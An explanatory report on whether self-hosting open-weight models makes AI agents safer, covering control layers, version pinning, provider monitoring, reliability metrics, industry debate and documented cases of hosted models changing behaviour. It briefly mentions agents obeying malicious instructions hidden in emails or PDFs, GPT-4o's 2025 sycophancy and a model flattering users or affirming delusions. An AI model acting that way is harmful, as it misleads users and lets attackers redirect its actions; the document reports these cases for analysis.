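# Self-hosted AI agents: whether full control over the model makes them safer

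## What an organisation controls when it runs the model itself

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a software tool, reads the result, chooses the next step and continues until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and keep databases up to date. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to use and is responsible for what it does.

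A deployer can pay a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The deployer can instead self-host, which means running a model with open weights on machines whose software it administers, whether it owns or rents them. A model has open weights if its developer has published the parameters for anyone to download and run under a licence.

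Self-hosting gives a deployer more control over an agent, but the gain is smaller than the term implies, because an agent has many layers and a deployer that buys its model from a provider may already control several of them.

### One step, from message to edited record

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to update her address. Her message first reaches the harness, the software around the model. The harness combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, and descriptions of the available tools into the model's input. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as a rule to verify identity before changing an account. In this case, one tool looks up a customer and another updates a record. A template then turns all of this into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes.

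The sequence goes to an inference engine, the program that loads the model's weights and does the arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that training fixed, usually billions of them, and the hardware, typically graphics processors, runs the input through them. Out comes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. Decoding settings then govern how the engine picks one token from those scores. The best known is temperature, *T*, which enters the formula for the probability of token *i*:

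p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over all tokens j

If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the engine picks the higher-scoring token about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99 percent of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, by convention, it always picks the top token. The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the output is complete.

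That output is only text, in this case the name of the update tool, a customer number and an address. Nothing in the database has changed yet. The harness parses the text, checks it against the agent's permissions and sends the request over the network to the tool, which edits the record. The harness then adds the tool's reply to the conversation, and the loop repeats.

A mistake can enter at any of these points, or come from no single one of them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed. They therefore analyse failures of the whole deployed system, which they sort into four levels. In the shop's case, a wrong postcode from the model would be a component failure. If the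 agent skips the identity check or retries a rejected update without limit, that is a loop failure. If it edits an account it has no authority to change, that is a conduct failure, and if nobody at the shop oversees such edits, there is also a governance failure.

### Four ways to host an agent

A provider's finished agent product leaves the deployer with the least work. The deployer writes instructions and may connect some tools, and the provider runs the rest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells such a product to businesses. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* states that users define the task, tools and guardrails while the company runs the agent loop. OpenAI released a similar product, the Agents API, in public beta on 10 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company supplies the harness and handles orchestration and error recovery.

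A deployer that wants its own loop can write the harness and call the provider's model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* directs such customers to the Messages API. A third option is to rent an open-weight endpoint, where the deployer chooses the model and another company serves it. A deployer that self-hosts also runs the server.

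The table shows who controls each layer. In the third column, "provider" means the company that runs the endpoint, which may differ from the company that trained the model.

| Layer | Provider's finished agent product | Provider's API, deployer's harness | Rented open-weight endpoint | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Provider | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| System prompt | Provider, with the deployer's instructions added | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
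| Model weights | Provider | Provider; the deployer picks a name from a list | Deployer picks the model; provider loads the copy | Deployer |
| Decoding settings | Provider | Deployer, where the API allows it | Deployer, where the API allows it | Deployer |
| Inference engine | Provider | Provider | Provider | Deployer |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider | Deployer, or the cloud company it rents from |
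| Network | Must stay open to the provider | Must stay open to the provider | Must stay open to the provider | Deployer, who can cut it |
| Tools | Provider's own, plus any the deployer connects | Deployer, plus any provider tools it switches on | Deployer | Deployer |

In the second column, the deployer takes over the harness from the vendor, and with it most of the control over tools. A deployer with its own harness already decides what the agent may touch, which actions need human approval and what is logged, even if the model runs on somebody else's servers. Many of the controls that Pan and colleagues recommend against failures of the loop and of conduct are part of the harness: validators, rollback, minimal permissions, and checks on each action that the agent cannot waive. Tight permissions and thorough tool logs are therefore mostly reasons to write one's own harness rather than to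 self-host the model. Self-hosting adds control over the weights, the engine and the hardware, and the option of cutting the network.

The table simplifies some cells, including the one on decoding settings. OpenAI warned customers who were about to migrate that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top_p (a setting that limits the choice to the most probable tokens) and returns no token probabilities. A deployer that built its tests around a temperature of zero loses that control on this model.

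The term "self-hosted" can also mislead. Anthropic offers "self-hosted sandboxes", which are restricted environments that limit what an agent's actions can reach. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, code execution and sensitive files stay on the customer's infrastructure while the agent loop stays on Anthropic's. This split is possible because, as an Anthropic engineering post describes, its engineers separated the sandbox, the harness and the log of everything that happened so that they could replace one without disturbing the others. The customer gains control over where the agent acts but not over the model, so such an agent is not self-hosted by the definition used here.

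### The engines, and who runs them

Deployers rarely write their own inference engine, and they have many to choose from. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 as of January 2026. They included software that can load a language model and generate text from it, supports open-weight or local models, and shows evidence of use (at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a working API).

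They sort the 200 by how much the user controls. About 61 percent are self-hosted libraries such as vLLM and llama.cpp, where the user manages the full stack and the hardware. About 26 percent are managed platforms such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, which run the computing and expose an API. The remaining 14 percent or so are aggregators and routers such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to third parties. The rented endpoint in the table covers both managed platforms and routers, but the deployer has less control with a router. On a managed platform, the engine, model revision, request batching and hardware may be hidden or change. A router can add its own retries, fall back to another server or translate the request's parameters.

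Pape and colleagues advise researchers to report what they can about the system they used. For a self-hosted model, that means the engine and its version, the exact model file, its numerical precision and the hardware. Customers of a managed platform can report the provider, the model name, the date and any identifiers the service exposes, and should treat the result as true of that date. The engine is worth reporting because changing it moved some benchmark scores by several points or more, even with the same weights and hardware.

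A deployer that chooses its own engine also takes on its upkeep. Of the 200 engines, 44 had received no changes to their main code for six months, and 43 of those were self-hosted projects, roughly a third of the self-hosted group. Anyone who picks one of these will probably have nobody to fix it.

### Aliases, snapshots and pinning

Control over the weights begins with control over which version a model name refers to. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version, while a snapshot is a name that the provider promises to keep on one version until it retires that version. OpenAI's API reference lists both gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, where the date marks the snapshot. Pinning means fixing a named version so that it changes only when the deployer changes it.

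The model behind an alias can change often. According to OpenAI's records, the company introduced an alias called chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and had updated the model behind it three times by 7 October, each time advising customers to use a different model for production work. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation for offering snapshots, which is that a new release improves most measures but some tasks may get worse, so customers can pin a snapshot.

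A pinned snapshot still has an end date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove gpt-image-1.5 and two other image models on 1 December. A self-hoster has no such deadline, since a downloaded model file keeps working as long as they have an engine and hardware that can run it.

Many developers appear to leave this control unused, though the figures are rough. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects that call language models for coding habits that weaken software without being outright bugs. The most common was failing to pin the model version, which their detector flagged in 381 projects (55 percent). In 304 projects, it flagged calls that left the temperature at the provider's default. The detector reads one file at a time, so it can flag a project that sets the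 version in another file, and about 13 percent of its pinning warnings were wrong in a hand-checked sample. Open-source Python code may also be sloppier than what companies run in production.

Self-hosting does not close that gap by itself. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues point out that moving names also exist in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and on Hugging Face, a site for downloading weights. A self-hoster whose setup script fetches a model by its general name can receive a different file a month later. The version is fixed only once the self-hoster has recorded exactly which file is running and stopped fetching new ones.

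### What the provider supplies besides the model

An organisation that leaves a provider's service also loses the provider's monitoring. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the user or developer intended, while the agent works on supported requests. These checks can raise a safety alert or stop a conversation for review. During 2026 OpenAI also added filter scores for inputs and outputs, a dashboard of blocked requests sorted by end user, and hard monthly spending limits that cut off further requests. The spending limits also restrict how many requests an agent stuck in a loop can make.

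A provider can also repair a hosted model centrally. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding that had made two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding images. Customers did not have to install anything, though OpenAI recommended that anyone who used images rerun their evaluations. A self-hoster with a comparable fault would have to notice it, find or write a fix, and install it. Until then the agent would keep misreading images.

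### What "safer" can mean

A "safer" agent may mean one that makes fewer errors, behaves more consistently, does less damage when it makes mistakes, or has faults that someone can find and repair quickly. Changing the hosting can improve one of these without improving another.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure reliability separately from how many tasks an agent gets right. They divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency (the same behaviour when the same task runs again), robustness (stable performance when a tool fails or someone rephrases the request), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety, which they use narrowly to mean that failures stay within bounds.

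Consistency of outcome can be measured by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* on each task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents can each be right 60 percent of the time over ten tasks and still score very differently. If one always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, it scores 1, the maximum. If the other solves each task in three runs out of five, it scores 0.04. A deployer can keep the first agent away from the four tasks it fails, but can't tell in advance which of the second agent's runs will fail. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so a high consistency score is not evidence of correctness.

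The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 8 percent of its tasks therefore scores 0.98, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2 percent. Most deployers would not regard the two as equal. Rabanser and colleagues see a related problem with averages, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where good results on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

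The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service with refunds, bookings and cancellations. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which is mildly encouraging for organisations that may have to use a smaller model to host it themselves. However, all 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none has open weights. The study also didn't test deliberate attacks, so an agent could score well and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a customer's email.

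Those four dimensions leave out quick diagnosis, which Pan and colleagues cover with two more, recoverability and governability. Recoverability includes the average time to detect a fault, the average time to repair it and the success of rollbacks. Governability is whether someone can audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time. Pan and colleagues also say that test results hold only for the exact configuration that produced them, so when the prompt, model, tools or workflow changes, the deployer should document the change and retest whatever it affects. A provider's customer can do that only for changes it knows about. A self-hoster that keeps track of what it installs can know about every change to the model and the engine, but it has to run the tests itself.

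## Three views on whether self-hosting makes agents safer

People disagree about whether the extra control makes an agent safer when the deployer also has to do the provider's work. Some think whoever is responsible for an agent should control every part that can change its behaviour. Others think a specialist provider runs a safer service than most deployers could. A third group would take control only where a particular job requires it and rent the rest.

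Almost everyone who argues publicly about whether self-hosting makes agents safer sells a product that their answer helps to promote. They also write more about privacy, price and dependence on suppliers than about accidents, so only some of their arguments apply to a shop whose agent edits customer records.

### Controlling every part that can change the agent

Supporters of full control argue that a deployer's test results hold only for the configuration it tested. If another company can change part of that configuration, the deployer may not find out until something goes wrong, and it is still responsible for the damage. They conclude that the deployer should control every part that could invalidate its tests if changed.

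NVIDIA, which sells graphics processors for running models and also publishes open models, takes this view in *Do you have to run your own model to freeze AI behavior?* It says a deployer that wants to freeze an agent's behaviour has to keep the model file together with the prompts, guardrails, software environment and test results. It calls self-hosting "the strongest way to freeze behavior you must own". It concedes that a provider's pinned version can be enough for low-risk work, and that regression tests, fallback models and contracts reduce the risk of surprises. But it objects that all of these still depend on the vendor keeping the model available.

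Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a company that has tested a document-sorting model on hundreds of its own cases. When the provider updates the model, the structure of its answers may change, and the company then has to repeat the tests on the provider's schedule. With a downloaded model, the company can keep the weights fixed while its engineers improve the prompts and document search. Outputs can still vary with the engine, the settings or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory), but the company decides when to change those.

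Red Hat, which sells a platform for running models on a company's own infrastructure, argues that self-hosting gives a company more control over its data and the investigation when an agent fails. In its example, a support agent tells a customer that the refund window is 90 days when the policy allows 30. The customer returns a $280 product on day 47, and the company honours the return. If the company used a model through a provider's API, the customer's name and purchase history went to another company's data centre, and the investigation will depend partly on what that provider kept and will share. If the company ran the model itself, the whole conversation stayed on its own servers, and its own staff will handle the incident. Red Hat admits that the agent could have made up the 90-day window in either case.

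That contrast is overstated, because the deployer's own harness logs would be enough to show what the agent told the customer. Self-hosting adds records of what happened inside the server, which help with faults that don't show in the text. It also keeps customer data from a third party, which is useful but would not have prevented the mistake.

Some support for self-hosting comes from government agencies, which have no product to sell. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to keep versions of an agent so that they can roll it back to known-good behaviour. They also recommend monitoring the agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, isolating it so that a failure cannot spread, and stating in policy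 who is responsible for the risk. Some of this, especially rollback, is easier for a deployer that holds the model's weights. But the agencies do not compare hosting arrangements, and they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a limit that would also apply to self-hosters.

Supporters of full control sometimes acknowledge its drawbacks. TechTarget's *Rethink the AI stack*, an opinion piece in favour of compact open-weight models, warns that a company running one owns "the entire operational surface". If the agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document, the company has no vendor to blame. The piece recommends letting the model only propose a database change while a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to allow it, which a customer of a hosted model can also do.

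### The open letter of July 2026

The best-known recent defence of open weights is NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and other organisations signed on 24 July. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter and reads it as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open weights.

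By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, according to the longer list of names in Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier AI lab that declined to sign.

The signatories argue that open weights let customers control their own data, evaluate and adapt models, and run them wherever the business requires. On safety, they write that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They argue that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They accept that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace.

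This gives a deployer less reason to self-host an agent than it may seem to. The signatories do not discuss agents or the value of a fixed version, and most of their arguments for open weights apply equally to a rented open-weight endpoint. Fireworks AI and Together AI, which sell such endpoints, also signed.

Safety can even be a reason not to freeze a model. Suppose researchers discover that a popular open model is easy to fool with instructions hidden in a PDF, and its developer publishes a corrected version. The shop benefits only if someone there hears about the new version and replaces the frozen one.

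Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that he agreed with much of the letter, including its point that open weights give customers greater control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said testing before release should settle such questions. He also denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it too has an interest in the debate.

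### Leaving the model to a provider

A provider employs people whose whole job is serving models, and it handles far more requests than any one customer. If a fault affects one request in a million, a shop that handles 100,000 requests a year will encounter it about once a decade and may not recognise it. A provider that handles ten million requests a day will encounter it about ten times a day, and one repair then protects every customer. Providers can usually offer stronger models as well. This is the best case for leaving the model with a provider, although the provider can encounter a fault without noticing it. For example, it won't know that the shop's refund window is 30 days unless the shop has told it, so it could miss an agent giving customers the wrong number.

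OpenAI sells hosted models and has also released open-weight ones. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that some businesses would need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its API and products. It also noted that after release it could not add protections to the models or revoke access to them. OpenAI was concerned about attackers, but the same limits apply to copies run by honest deployers.

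Amodei likewise considers open-weight models potentially riskier because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. His main examples are cyberattacks and biological attacks, and he doubts that legitimate US businesses would carry them out. These examples have little bearing on a shop's accidents. His worry that powerful models may have serious alignment problems is more relevant. If a self-hosted agent starts to act against its instructions, no provider is monitoring it, so the deployer has to notice.

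Most criticism of self-hosting itself comes from people who sell alternatives. Gates, who wrote *Running on-premise in an agentic world*, is chief architect of Duco, which sells data-reconciliation software as a cloud service. He points out that the frontier models aren't available for private deployment and that, because upgrades are expensive and disruptive, "firms stay on versions longer than they should". NVIDIA considers staying on one version a benefit because it avoids surprises. An old version may be stable or merely out of date, depending on whether it still does the job well and whether anyone has found something wrong with it.

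Gates is less persuasive on cloud upgrades. He says that when a better model appears, the platform adds it, the customer's staff can use it the same day, and the security review doesn't have to start over. Perhaps it doesn't, but someone still has to check what the new model does with the customer's tools and permissions. His article is also mainly about cost and keeping up with the technology, and he doesn't compare accident rates.

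Prasad Tharippala, a security chief at Versa, which sells network security products, offers a more careful version. In Help Net Security's *What 90 days and a small budget can buy* (2026), he says that running a model in-house can improve control but "does not automatically make the deployment more secure". The organisation becomes responsible for hardening, patching, access control, monitoring, evaluation and incident response. He says companies often assume that their existing infrastructure or security staff can absorb this work, but that running models at scale is a different discipline. He wants targeted retesting after any change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions, which would make same-day upgrades difficult. For many organisations, he recommends a mixture of in-house and managed services.

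### Taking control only where the work needs it

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, advocates that mixture. It advises clients to sort the things each workload depends on by what would happen if they lost control of them. A company must control anything whose loss would create an unacceptable regulatory, security or continuity risk, such as encryption keys or audit evidence. It should control things that would be expensive to recreate, such as its test suites, prompts and workflow logic. It can rent whatever is easy to replace, which for many organisations includes general-purpose models and computing power.

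The firm rejects the idea that responsibility requires full control, writing that "accountability for third-party AI doesn't mean you have to self-host it." It cites Singapore, where the financial regulator expects banks to use auditable AI and tightly control sensitive information, which they can do without owning the model or the hardware. But HTX, a Singaporean public-safety agency, runs its own processors because some government bodies will not accept the risk of losing access to computing.

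In a companion article, Thoughtworks names three things that a company should own wherever the model runs: the evaluations that define good performance, the data and policies that shape behaviour, and the routing layer that selects a model for each request. A deployer that writes its own harness and calls a provider's API can already own all three. Following this advice, the shop could well use a pinned hosted model for its support agent and keep control of the refund rules, permissions and logs.

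Thoughtworks itself uses a mixture. Its gateway sends some requests to self-hosted models, but most still go to commercial providers. Hardware sellers like the idea too. Dell's *The Agentic AI Continuum* says that "Hybrid is not a compromise." *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released a version of its managed agents that lets customers run the harness and sandboxes and keep the credentials and session history, while the Claude model remains hosted. A change to the hosted model can still alter how these agents behave.

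Dividing control also has drawbacks that its advocates discuss less. A company with both hosted and self-hosted models has two systems to test. A router that moves requests between them can change an agent's behaviour, because two similar refund requests may go to different models. The provider and the deployer also can't share control of the weights for a single request, because only one of them runs the model. A deployer who is advised to decide case by case therefore still needs a way to choose between hosted and self-hosted models.

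### Comparing the accident losses

One way is to compare the expected losses from accidents, meaning how often each kind of accident happens multiplied by its average cost, over a year. The fair comparison is between self-hosting and a pinned hosted model with the same harness. Otherwise self-hosting gets credit for permissions and logs that the deployer could have had anyway. Self-hosting lowers the expected losses if

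S + D + C > E + U + M + W

The left side contains the losses that self-hosting avoids through stability (S), diagnosis (D) and containment (C). The right side contains the losses it adds through the deployer's own serving errors (E), unpatched software (U), lost provider monitoring (M) and weaker models (W). The inequality follows because the self-hoster's losses equal the hosted customer's losses, minus the left side, plus the right side. Each accident should count only once, even if several factors contributed to it.

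Stability (S) covers harm from changes in behaviour that come from the provider. It is the number of harmful changes a year, times the requests each one spoils before it is fixed, times the average loss per spoiled request. Pinning makes S smaller because fewer changes get through. Diagnosis (D) covers the losses a deployer avoids by using full server access to find and repair faults sooner. D can be negative, since a provider that has seen the same fault elsewhere may repair it before a lone deployer has worked out what is wrong. Containment covers damage that self-hosting prevents by letting the deployer cut the network or keep data on its own machines. It excludes damage that a sandbox or tight permissions would have prevented with a hosted model.

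Serving errors are mistakes in running the model. Red Hat says that a wrong parser, temperature or tool-call format can make tool calls fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. It also says that small inconsistencies in handling tokens add up over a long task, so that by the fourth or fifth turn the model is working from degraded context. According to OpenAI's card, the software should remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a long conversation before the next turn. If a deployer's software leaves it in, the agent may do worse without any error message. Providers also make serving errors, but those belong in S.

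Unpatched software (U) leaves known security holes in the engine, the operating system and everything else on the server. There is a tradeoff between U and S, because a deployer that freezes the whole server also keeps its holes. The deployer can freeze only the weights and still patch the engine, but a new engine version can change the model's outputs. Each patch therefore calls for a regression suite, which is a fixed set of test tasks run before and after a change to find what got worse.

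Losing the provider's monitoring matters only for accidents that the provider would have caught and the deployer's own checks would miss. An open model may partly make up for this loss. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, provide their full written reasoning, which the deployer can log and search.

The expected loss from using a weaker model, W, is the extra rate of harmful mistakes multiplied by the number of requests and the average loss per mistake. W may be close to zero for a narrow sorting task and large for a long chain of actions. It also depends on the deployer's hardware, which limits the models they can run. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one needs as little as 16. At their highest reasoning setting, the larger model completed 67.8 percent of tasks in a simulated retail customer-service test and the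 smaller one completed 54.8 percent. A shop that can afford only the smaller machine would therefore be using a model that scored 13 percentage points lower, though not every failed task does harm.

As an invented example, suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 requests a year, a harmful mistake costs $50, and the best model the shop can host makes harmful mistakes on an extra 0.2 percent of requests. W is then $10,000 a year. Suppose also that the provider makes two bad changes a year, and each causes harmful mistakes on 1 percent of requests until the shop corrects for it. Those mistakes cost about $960 a week. If each correction takes one week, S is about $1,900 a year. S would equal W if each correction took a little over five weeks.

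The weaker model makes its extra mistakes all year, whereas a bad change does harm only until someone deals with it. A hosted customer that runs its regression suite weekly could therefore remove much of S without self-hosting. But NVIDIA's point about availability still applies, because a customer that notices a problem can't go back to the old version if the provider has withdrawn it.

Rare disasters could outweigh all of this. A 2 percent yearly chance of a $500,000 loss also has an expected cost of $10,000, and the shop could run for decades without learning whether the true chance was 2 percent or 0.2 percent. C and M depend heavily on such events, so they are the hardest terms to estimate.

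The inequality also omits the cost of prevention. Self-hosting may reduce accidents and still be a poor use of money if the extra staff and hardware cost more than the losses avoided. Spending less on staff doesn't solve this, because it raises E, U and M.

### Where the views part

People who accept the inequality can still disagree about the size of its terms. The main disputes are these:

- How often a pinned hosted model still gets worse. Advocates of full control expect hidden changes and forced retirements to do serious damage. If pinning prevents most of it, S is small and their case loses its best argument.

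- Who finds a fault first. Red Hat assumes that staff with the whole record will get there sooner. The case for providers assumes that experience across many customers counts for more. The answer probably differs between a fault in the engine, which many customers share, and a mistake about one shop's refund policy.

- What a provider's monitoring catches. A system that looks for misuse or misaligned behaviour may stop an agent that is trying to get round its restrictions and do nothing about a polite, well-formed, wrong refund. If ordinary business mistakes make up most of the losses, M is small.

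- How much the stronger model matters for the task. Gates treats access to the frontier as decisive, while Thoughtworks found an open model, GLM 5.3, good enough for many everyday coding tasks in its internal evaluations. Both can be right about different work.

- Whether the agent can do its job without an outside connection. If it has to send email or take payments, the deployer cannot cut the network completely, and C shrinks towards what a good sandbox would provide anyway.

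- Which deployer to imagine. NVIDIA describes one that keeps its test results, prompts and software environment together and runs its own change process. Tharippala describes companies that hand the work to an existing team and hope it copes. With the same model and the same hardware, the first company could come out ahead and the second behind, so a good part of the argument is about how many deployers resemble each.

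## How hosted models change without the deployer acting

The stability a deployer gains by holding the weights depends on how often provider-side changes make hosted models worse, by how much, and for how long. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes replacing or removing the model behind a name from keeping the model but delivering it differently. Pinning a snapshot protects a deployer from replacement until the provider retires the snapshot, but the provider can still change its servers.

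The evidence is incomplete because most of it comes from incidents that providers chose to explain or from researchers who happened to be measuring at the time. It is a better guide to how large the changes were and how long they lasted than to how often they happen.

### Why small changes matter to an agent

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failed step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *p*⁵⁰. If the success rate per step falls from 99.5 to 99 percent, which is one more failure in every 200 steps, the share of tasks the agent completes falls from 78 to 61 percent.

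A deployer that tests only single steps could easily miss such a change. By the standard sample-size formula, it would need about 4,700 single-step tests both before and after the change to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If it tested complete tasks instead, it would need about 110 before and 110 after, although each task has 50 steps.

Real agents often recover from failed steps, for example by retrying a rejected tool call or noticing that they opened the wrong file. If the agent in this example repaired 80 percent of its failed steps, it would complete 95 percent of tasks before the change and 90 percent after it. Failures also tend to cluster, so the steps are not independent. The 17-point loss is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

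### Names that move to a new version

Some providers tell customers that the model behind a name will change. According to Google's documentation for Vertex AI, its cloud platform, an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. DeepSeek's release history shows successive versions offered under the name deepseek-chat. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites both and notes that customers can at least find out about changes that a provider documents.

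*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of how a new version can change a model's behavior, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" almost every time, so its accuracy was close to chance.

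The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, writing 638 characters on average, but in June it did not follow the instruction and wrote about four. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 percent, so most of the fall in GPT-4's score came from the June version no longer following it. A deployer that had tuned its prompts to the March version would have lost the benefit of that work.

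The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly also fell, from 52 to 10 percent. Critics replied that much of the drop came from formatting marks the June version put around its code, which a person would ignore but which stopped the code from running. Chen and colleagues also report more formatting mistakes in June. The criticism is fair as a response to the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But if a harness runs the code exactly as it arrives, the agent breaks whether the cause is formatting or worse programming.

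Some difference between two runs of the same version is normal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice, and its answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. By comparison, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's final answers changed between March and June on a second maths task, counting numbers with a particular property. Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI dated separately, so their results show what can happen to a customer on an alias but are not evidence that a pinned version drifted.

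In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recount in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that OpenAI blamed a training update that had given too much weight to short-term user approval, and rolled it back within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. A support agent with the same fault might grant a refund to any customer who insisted, even if the shop's policy didn't allow it.

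An update behind an unchanged API name can also make a model safer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the model that ChatGPT users were getting, using its API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. A second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded the replies. Harmful behaviour included flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour included disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In mid-August 2025, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

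The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, and the August results come from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench. However, ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in the test setup is a less likely explanation for the change in gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI offers that name so that developers can test what ChatGPT users get, which means the model behind it is supposed to change. A deployer that relied in October on tests from August would still have been wrong about how its agent behaved.

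### Faults on the provider's servers

A provider can also make a model worse by accident without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults on the company's servers degraded some of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers, which were configured for a new version with a one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

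Customers who used the same model through another company's cloud were much less exposed. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. The same model can therefore be more or less reliable depending on where a deployer buys access.

The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. An unlucky agent could therefore get one degraded answer after another, which is harder to recover from than a single mistake. But fewer runs would have been affected than if each request had been routed independently. With an independent 0.8 percent chance of each request going to the wrong server, an agent making 50 requests would have had a 33 percent chance of at least one misrouted request.

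The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third fault was in the step that finds the most probable next tokens. On TPUs, where several chips share this calculation, Anthropic used a fast approximate search instead of an exact one. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the search returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until late August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt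 could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent's ability to recover reduces the harm from a fault but also makes the fault harder to find. Privacy controls also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read.

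This is Anthropic's own account, and it gives the share of requests that went to the wrong server, not the share of tasks that failed as a result. A self-hoster would have avoided all three faults but could have introduced similar ones.

### Changes to the product around the model

A deployer that uses a provider's agent product also depends on the provider's harness and default settings. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected, so a deployer that called the model from its own harness would have avoided all three changes.

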